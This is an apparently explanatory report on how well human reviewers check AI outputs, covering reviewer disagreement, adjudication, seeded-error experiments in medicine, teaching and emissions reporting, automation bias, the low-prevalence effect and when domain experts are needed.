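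For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in AI-written hotel descriptions, with two workers checking each description against its source. Agreement between the two was low, and carelessness was a large part of the problem. Their F1 was between 0.11 and 0.20 if the marked passages had to overlap and carry the same error label, and between 0.28 and 0.34 if overlap was enough. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks that used planted errors, such as a Hudson River view from a Dubai hotel, despite a bonus for doing so. When the company's own experts examined a sample of the marked passages, they found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long source text marked it as wrong.

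People who weren't looking needed more time or a better reason to search, or they needed to be replaced. A clearer standard would not have helped them. They were crowd workers, but experts are inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An organisation can run the same test by giving reviewers an output they judged some weeks earlier, without telling them. If reviewers often contradict themselves, some of their disagreement with colleagues is random variation.

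A vague standard produces disagreement even among careful reviewers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts to rate 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other offered support. With little or no training, the experts answered 21 questions drawn from four rating schemes, three already published and one introduced in the paper. Agreement between individual pairs of experts, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than near misses, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

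| What the experts judged | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| How much practical advice the reply gave | 0.77 |
| Whether the reply tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| How far the supporter used paraphrase to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 |

Reviewers can point to advice and questions in the text, but each expert must decide what counts as "communicating an understanding." A better standard would name the words or actions that a reviewer should look for.

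Borderline categories also lower agreement. In *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of AI summaries with labelled hallucinations, annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows more than two reviewers) of 0.75 for summaries that were clearly sound or clearly faulty. Alpha fell to 0.58 when the researchers scored "questionable" cases as a separate class.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because the case is too vague. In HealthBench, physicians split on 28% of cases when the patient's question was ambiguous or lacked important information, compared with 13% when nothing was uncertain. They also split on only 13% of cases where medicine has no settled answer. Physicians can agree on whether an answer says "the evidence is mixed" without agreeing on the best treatment. Supplying missing context is therefore sensible, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that these categories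 of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Rewriting the guidelines also has limits. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), researchers ran a pilot, studied the disagreements, revised their instructions for marking hallucinations and had three people label every text again. Agreement, measured by kappa, was still only 0.39 to 0.55.

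Some disagreements persist because more than one answer is defensible. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated each response on eight five-point scales. Depending on the scale, only 9% to 30% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed somewhat more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning ADHD.

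The psychiatrists agreed least when rating how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the system reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different, reasonable views of good care, and that further training would not remove the difference.

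But a standard can settle such a question for a particular organisation. The rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) explicitly marks a chatbot down for failing to tell or remind users that it is an AI. Six clinicians used a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They received training beforehand and feedback during the work, and their alpha was 0.77. The comparison with the psychiatrists is loose, since the tasks and measures differed and all six clinicians worked for the company that developed the rubric. The result does suggest that a written decision removes some clashes of outlook from the ratings. The decision may still be a bad one, and clinicians may apply it without agreeing with it.

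### Double review and adjudication

To find out how much its reviewers disagree, an organisation needs independent double review, where two people check the same output without seeing each other's verdict. Each should record their verdict, the location of any error and their reasons before they discuss it. A second review adds little if the reviewer can see that a senior colleague has already approved the output.

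The usual next step is adjudication, in which a third person, often a more experienced one, decides the cases on which the two reviewers disagree. In the example of the 100 outputs, the adjudicator would receive the 16 outputs that only one reviewer flagged, along with the source material and both reviewers' reasons, but preferably not their names. If the reviewers read the standard differently, the adjudicator should settle its meaning and have the wording changed, or the same dispute will recur.

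Studies have settled disagreements between reviewers in different ways. Bentley and colleagues took the majority view of their three clinicians. Of 450 ratings, 336 were unanimous, 113 split two to one, and the psychologist on the panel decided the only three-way split. The FaithBench annotators worked alone first and then discussed their differences, and they were encouraged to hold their ground if they were confident. Without that encouragement, reviewers may give in to whoever is more senior or more stubborn.

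In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts independently marked hallucinations in 100 AI-written summaries. On average, they agreed on only 0.67 of the 1.14 hallucinations per summary. Each spent about 20 hours on the marking, then 4 hours agreeing on a final list.

Adjudication makes sense for the missed dose change, because the record can show who is right, but it makes less sense for the psychiatrists' disagreement. Jafari and colleagues warn that forcing a single verdict there would produce a false consensus, and that averaging is no better. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, a mark that neither psychiatrist gave. Averaging also hides how much reviewers disagree. Marks of 5 and 1 have the same average as two 3s, but reviewers need to discuss the first response, while the second may just be mediocre.

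It is better to keep both marks, with the reasons, and to send the output to whoever is responsible for the decision when the marks differ widely. That person still has to choose, but the log will show that they chose between two defensible views rather than corrected an error. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their general approach before they start, so that an organisation knows whose outlook its ratings represent.

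### Is expert review worthless, and is consensus truth?

Expert review can still be useful even when agreement is as low as the worst of these figures, and Jafari and colleagues themselves say that expert evaluation "remains essential". Across all eight scales, 27% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's marks reflected differences between responses. For the average of three psychiatrists the figure was 53%, and by the standard formula it would pass 75% with nine. Averaging is reasonable for comparing two AI products over hundreds of responses, although it blends the psychiatrists' outlooks. It doesn't make one reviewer's verdict on a single response more reliable, and a second reviewer is most useful there. Reviewers also agree much better on specific, visible matters, such as whether a reply gives advice, than on overall quality.

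The opposite mistake is to treat agreement as proof that reviewers are right. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared error. If two police officers check an AI-drafted report against the same faulty transcript, they may agree perfectly and both be wrong. Reviewers with the same employer and training are especially likely to miss the same errors, which is one reason to be cautious about the 0.77 among the six clinicians.

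Kumar and colleagues found such a gap in one of their four sets of conversations. The experts agreed with one another fairly well about how supported a person would feel, with an average kappa of 0.60. But the people who had asked for support also reported how they felt, and on six of the nine questions the median kappa between them and the experts was only 0.11. The researchers point out that the support-seekers may have been too generous out of politeness, so the experts may still be right, though their agreement with one another doesn't establish that.

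In the example of the 100 outputs, both reviewers passed 82, so no adjudicator would see them. Finding the errors that both reviewers missed requires auditing those 82.

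## How many errors do reviewers catch?

Missed errors leave no record in everyday work, so researchers measure detection rates by planting errors, called seeded errors, in the material. The results of four recent experiments vary widely. In one, the same group of reviewers missed 18% of one kind of error and 69% of another.

### Errors that got through

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 messages from patients, with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send" in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors:

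- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general information about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, a news article on the study, reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A clinic therefore can't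 assume that an edited draft has been properly checked. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

With only 20 participants, the percentages are rough. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment with a more mechanical task, in which 2,784 crowd workers in the US checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. No AI system produced the figures. The researchers wrote the wrong ones themselves, modelling them on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table.

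| What was wrong with the figure | Share of the time that workers caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or category of emissions | About 77% |
| Breaks the rules for which figures count | 31% |

The rules needed to catch the third kind of error were at the bottom of every screen, but workers had to understand them and apply them to an unfamiliar table, which is harder than comparing two numbers. Lack of understanding also produced false alarms. Workers had to know about two methods of accounting for purchased electricity to see that one of the AI's figures was correct, and only 21% accepted it.

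Overall, the workers judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, compared with half for random guessing. They spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether their answer was right or wrong, so nobody could have used review times to tell which answers to trust.

### What a wrong answer does to people's own judgement

Neither experiment included people working without AI, so participants may have missed some of these errors anyway. A physician who overlooks a possible blood clot when reviewing an AI draft might also overlook it when writing the reply without one.

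*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include such a comparison. In three experiments, the two Wharton School researchers gave 1,372 participants seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with AI access could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

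The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no access to the chat.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI available and set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. They opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it would have misled them, so they followed the AI's wrong answer on about 42% of all those puzzles. Across all three experiments, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time.

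Even these lower figures exaggerate the damage, since many people would have given the AI's wrong answer on their own. The fairer measure is the drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, roughly 14 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar drop in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

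Participants with access to the AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average against 65% for those without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, found similar overconfidence. Participants often said they were highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round didn't correct this. Organisations therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

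The participants in the puzzle experiments were looking for help and had not been asked to check the AI's work, so a reviewer with that explicit job might be more suspicious. Some participants in the third experiment had a reason to be suspicious, because they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chat, compared with 20% in the control group.

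Money alone may not be enough. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance at a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, and found no meaningful improvement. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely, or the workers may already have been trying their best. Feedback may have made the difference in the puzzle experiment, but Shaw and Nave introduced payments and feedback together, so their results can't separate the two.

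### The same error from an AI and from a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece treated an error differently when it was attributed to AI. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The same wrong mark was labelled as coming from a colleague for some teachers and from an AI system for others. It was too harsh in one version, where four of the student's five answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the work deserved 2. The teachers received a checklist showing which answers were correct, then gave their own mark.

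The researchers measured the result with what they call the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = | teacher's mark − deserved mark |

If the work deserved an 8, a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

| Deserved mark | Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 (harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
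| 2 | 5 (lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was harsh, the AI label made the teachers' marks less fair. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was lenient, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

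So the teachers were more willing to let a student's mark stay too low if an AI system had suggested it. Goulas and colleagues think strictness makes an AI grader look competent. Their evidence is weak, because they asked the teachers about the grader only after the teachers had given their marks. They also report in one place that teachers considered the human grader more able, and in another that labelling the grader as AI made it seem more able.

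The label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' error. They were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average under either label, even with the correct answers marked for them.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is usually the first explanation people give. The harsh marks are the best evidence for it in these experiments, because only the label differed. But the lenient marks show that people don't always defer to machines.

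Reviewers' attitudes to AI are also related to how many errors they catch. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of their workers about AI a week before the task. Those who liked AI more accepted more wrong figures, while the sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. In the puzzle experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. These results don't show that organisations should hire sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the workers' results were wrong, which made being quick to reject a good strategy. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, the same habit could lead reviewers to reject many more correct figures than wrong ones.

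Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or draft to pull later judgements towards it, whoever produced it. It probably accounts for much of the gap in the teachers' marks. Teachers may have given more than 2 to work that deserved 2 out of kindness, but that wouldn't explain why they gave less than 8 to work that deserved 8. The size of the effect is unknown because no group of teachers marked the same exercises without a suggested mark. Anchoring would also explain why some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in. Someone editing a draft about stomach viruses may work on improving its advice when they should first ask whether the child has a stomach virus.

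AI errors may get through because the text is so fluent, as many people suspect, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly, though it calls the idea plausible. Shaw and Nave also suggest it, but all the answers in their experiments came from the same fluent chatbot, so they couldn't compare them with less fluent ones. Fluency isn't necessary for people to miss errors, since the workers checking emissions saw only a number in a stock sentence and still missed many.

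Reviewers also miss errors because flagging one often creates work. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a fault in a letter may have to rewrite it, whereas approving it takes one click. Checking takes effort too, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

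Fatigue is a plausible reason for missed errors, but none of the four experiments tested it. Psychologists have documented a "vigilance decrement", in which people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time goes on. But Beck and colleagues' workers spent only about nine minutes on their ten tables, which the researchers acknowledge may have been too short for fatigue to show, and each teacher marked only one exercise. Classic vigilance experiments also differ from document review because their signals appear briefly and vanish, while a draft letter stays in view until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about X-rays.

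Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure. With only 30 seconds per puzzle, people followed wrong AI answers about as often as they did without a limit (72% against 75%). But under the limit, those who rejected the AI's answer were less likely to find the right one.

### When errors are rare

As an AI system improves, reviewers have to read more sound outputs for each faulty one. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established the effect, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half of the trials and 30% when one appeared in 1% of trials, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

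There are at least two reasons for this. After many trials with nothing to find, people can get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and stop searching too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this explanation. People may also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which is partly reasonable. When a system has ten faulty outputs in 1,000 and only one in eighteen of the reviewer's flags is right, most vague suspicions are unfounded.

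Radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards show the same effect as students in a laboratory, and it has proved difficult to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It also occurs among people who label images to train AI systems. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, where one image in ten contained a target, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets.

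We don't know whether the effect is as strong when people read AI-written text, because finding an object in a picture is different from checking a claim against a patient's record. None of the four experiments compared rare errors with common ones. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but they had no second group whose drafts contained more errors.

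*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that a visible failure makes people careful for only a very short time, though the samples were small. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one in which the AI agent had visibly failed. When they did one defect-free task in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. Beck and colleagues, however, found no such benefit. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start did about as well on the rest as those who saw three correct ones.

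### From the laboratory to real work

In all four experiments, errors were far more common than they should be in any system that an organisation has chosen to use.

| Experiment | Share of outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 22% (4 of 18 drafts) |
| Shaw and Nave | About 50% |
| Beck and colleagues | 57% (4 of the 7 figures that counted) |
| Goulas and colleagues | 100% (one mark per teacher) |

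If the low-prevalence effect applies to AI outputs, reviewers at work will catch a smaller share of similar errors than these participants did. The teachers' task was also unusually easy, as Goulas and colleagues acknowledge, because real exercises don't come with a list of the correct answers.

Other differences could make real reviewers better than study participants. A physician in a simulation knows that no patient will come to harm, and a crowd worker has little reason to care about a company's emissions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that having a stake in the result matters a lot. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias. The four that did not all had domain experts doing tasks that suited their work. Where experts did show the bias on a realistic task, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies used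 crowd workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by working fast.

But the physicians and teachers were professionals doing familiar tasks, and they let many errors through. Expertise and a realistic task don't guarantee good review, at least in a simulation.

The seeded errors may also differ from those of current systems. Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, and Goulas and colleagues used the same model to check that their grading errors were realistic. That model is now old, though both studies may still be good evidence about how people review. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and if the remaining ones are subtler, these experiments overestimate how many of them reviewers will catch. A misspelt medicine name, for instance, is probably not a typical error in a draft by a late 2026 model.

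Evidence from real clinical use is less alarming. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilots in which clinicians used AI drafts to reply to real patients. They used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. In the simulation, by contrast, over a third of physicians sent each faulty draft untouched. The pilots suggest that clinicians don't simply approve whatever the AI writes. However, researchers often measured the amount of editing and the length of messages, and neither measure is enough to tell whether a clinician caught a dangerous error. The simulation showed that people can edit a draft and still leave its worst mistake in place.

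### Catching fewer errors can still mean less harm

If errors become rarer, the detection rate may fall, but this doesn't necessarily make an improved AI system more dangerous. What matters to patients and customers is how many errors are left after review:

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The figures from the visual search experiment show how the two changes can work against each other. They come from searches of pictures, so for AI outputs they only illustrate the arithmetic.

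| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share that the reviewer misses | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

Far fewer errors get past the second reviewer, even though that reviewer's miss rate is over four times as high, because the AI system makes one fiftieth as many errors. The number of errors left after review falls whenever the system's error rate drops by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises.

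The AI's own error rate also limits how many errors a careless reviewer can miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors cut the error rate from 5% to 2%. If a new version makes errors in only 1% of outputs, the final error rate cannot exceed 1%, even if the reviewer catches none of them.

A small improvement is riskier. If the new version still makes errors in 4% of outputs, and the reviewer relaxes and catches only 45% of them, then 2.2% of the letters go out with errors. That is slightly worse than before, although someone who looked only at the AI system's test scores would expect the letters to be better.

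The total harm also depends on how many outputs people use and how serious the remaining errors are. A clinic that sends 100 AI-drafted replies a day with a residual error rate of 2% sends two faulty ones. If a better system lowers the rate to 0.6% but the clinic now sends 500 replies a day, it sends three faulty ones. Those three could also do more harm than the earlier two if the new system no longer misspells medicines but still misses blood clots.

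## Which outputs can a generalist judge, and which need a domain expert?

More time or a better checklist may help a reviewer who misses errors through haste, but will not help one who lacks the knowledge to recognise them. An organisation therefore has to work out which checks need knowledge that a careful ordinary reader lacks. This depends more on the check than on the subject of the output.

An AI-drafted letter to a patient with migraine might correctly give her age, how often she has migraines and the date of her heart attack, then suggest sumatriptan, a common migraine medicine. An office worker with the patient's record can confirm those three facts. But people who have had a heart attack should not take sumatriptan, because it can narrow the arteries of the heart, and this warning is in neither the letter nor the record.

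The same problem arises in law and accounting. A legal memo might quote *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the 1984 decision that told US courts to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A generalist can find the case and confirm the quotation, but a lawyer in the field knows that the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. If a report gives a supermarket chain a gross margin of 70%, a generalist can check the division, but an accountant who knows retail will suspect the underlying figures because supermarkets' gross margins are far lower.

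| Question | What the reviewer needs | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the names, dates and figures match the record? | The record | Generalist |
| Does the cited case, article or guideline exist? | A search tool | Generalist |
| Does the output contain everything the standard lists? | The written standard | Generalist |
| Will an ordinary reader understand it? | No knowledge of the subject | Generalist (an expert may not notice that a term is obscure) |
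| Does the code pass the tests supplied with it? | The tests and a way to run them | Generalist |
| Does the source support the claim? | The source, and the ability to understand it | Generalist for a plain statement, expert for a technical one |
| Is the cited authority still valid on this point? | A current database, and a sense of which changes matter | Generalist for an obvious warning flag, expert otherwise |
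| Is a warning, test or exception missing? | Knowledge of what should be there | Expert |
| Is this figure plausible? | Familiarity with normal values | Expert |
| Does the translation keep the meaning? | Both languages, and often the subject | Translator |
| Could an attacker exploit this code? | Knowledge of how attacks work | Security engineer |

Generalists cannot always do an expert's check, even when they are given the source. The crowd workers who checked emissions figures had the relevant rules on every screen, yet they missed most of the figures that broke them. Cancer guidelines are even harder to apply, because they are long and change often, and patients' notes are complicated. In *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI treatment recommendations for lung cancer, oncologists used each patient's notes to follow the decision tree in the US guidelines. A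 generalist could not judge the AI's recommendation by comparing it with the treatment the patient received, because that treatment also depends on the patient's wishes and on which drugs are available.

### Translators and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators and crowd workers rate the same news translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. Each language pair had ten versions, some by human translators and the rest by machine translation systems from 2020. These are the average ratings and ranks for four of the ten English-to-German versions.

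| Translation | Professionals | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.16 (1st) | 5.31 (1st) |
| Human paraphrase | 4.32 (3rd) | 5.04 (5th) |
| Best machine translation | 3.95 (4th) | 5.11 (3rd) |
| Weakest machine translation | 3.32 (10th) | 4.85 (10th) |

The crowd workers gave every version a score of about five. They agreed with the professionals about the best and worst versions, but they ranked the best machine translation above the paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. The two groups disagreed more about translations from Chinese into English. The crowd workers' favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The professionals ranked one human translation second, but the crowd workers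 ranked it seventh.

Expertise probably explains most of this difference, though each sentence had three ratings from professionals and only one from a crowd worker. Extra ratings reduce random variation, but they would not make the professionals stricter.

The study's better-known result is weaker evidence about expertise. Professionals who marked errors with the MQM scheme produced a very different ranking of the systems from the official ratings of WMT 2020, the annual competition the systems had entered. For Chinese to English, where crowd workers had compared each output with a human translation rather than the Chinese source, the two rankings were negatively correlated. But the correlation was also low for English to German, where the competition's raters were researchers and translators. The rating method and the number of ratings also differed, so the raters' knowledge can't be the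 whole explanation.

Most of the automatic scoring programs that Freitag and colleagues tested matched the professionals' ranking more closely than the competition's human ratings did. An organisation that tries to save money by hiring generalists to judge meaning may therefore get worse results than it would from software that costs almost nothing.

### Lay readers and medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether members of the public could tell good medical answers from poor ones. The researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3, a now very old language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. The researchers selected 30 AI answers of high accuracy, 30 AI answers of low accuracy and 30 doctors' answers,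 and ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In the second experiment, 96 people each rated ten randomly chosen answers without knowing who had written them.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
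| How well the reader understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

If these readers had been reviewers who flagged answers by rating them "not valid", they would have caught 13% of the low-accuracy answers but flagged 19% of the doctors' answers.

For example, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee, which sounds cautious and sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the surgery treats something else. Some of the doctors had typed in haste, and an answer about taping an American football player's fingers contains several spelling mistakes. Readers can judge how clear an answer is, and the doctors' answers were the least clear.

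The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a "low accuracy" answer was not necessarily wrong. An answer fell into that group if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also knew they were rating an AI system. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, they scored the AI's answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the source of the answers, found no significant difference. Knowing the source may not be the only reason for the different results, because the two groups contained different people, but some "low accuracy" answers may have been better than that rating suggests. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient and had nothing to check the answers against.

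### When the AI explains its answer

Many AI systems give reasons for their answers, and non-experts might hope to judge the reasons even if they can't judge the answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 members of the public. Each person looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided, once with an AI system's help and once without, whether each mark was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its verdict and confidence, while others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

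| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, gives the figures for written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%". They are percentage points, as the overall gain confirms:

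(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65

The middle column matters most for quality assurance, because organisations have reviewers for the cases where the AI is wrong. Written explanations did the most harm in those cases. They applied real criteria to unclear features of the skin, and rarely invented features. When the AI called one harmless mole melanoma, for example, the explanation was that its two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign but was a poor reason in this case. When the AI was right, people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, even if dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

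Across all four kinds of help, participants were right 75.8% of the time with the AI, up from 69.7% without it. The AI alone was right 83.3% of the time. So these lay reviewers would have made the results worse by overruling the AI, and would still have missed many of its errors.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in a photograph. Wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas non-experts may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

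That may be true, but without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much. The lay participants, who had an easier task, started near 70%. The physicians also often failed to take good advice. The AI was right in about four fifths of cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right in only a third, although the correct disease was among their top three about 60% of the time. They may have rejected some of the bad suggestions because they were reluctant to accept suggestions in general.

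A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the idea that clinical experience protects against overreliance on AI, though it protected the physicians only partly. When the physicians saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, more of them misdiagnosed every case that the AI got wrong.

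### Experts follow wrong suggestions too

Radiologists reading mammograms are far more expert at their task than a family doctor looking at a rare rash. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

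| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than right. When the suggestion was right, the accuracy of the most and least experienced groups differed by less than three percentage points. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their accuracy on mostly correct outputs would therefore see little difference between them.

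The figures of around 80% come from cases in which the AI gave the right answer, so not all of the fall is harm done by the AI. Nobody knows how these radiologists would have done without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the experiment only simulated an AI system, so the percentages do not apply directly to hospitals.

A smaller experiment from 2026 includes the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade news article, reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. When it marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% without it. The tool's missed cancers misled these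 readers more than its false alarms did. This suggests that people reviewing AI text may also overlook omissions, although reading an X-ray is a different task.

Some experts do resist an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the least experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without the AI. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without it. With only nine readers, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change the result.

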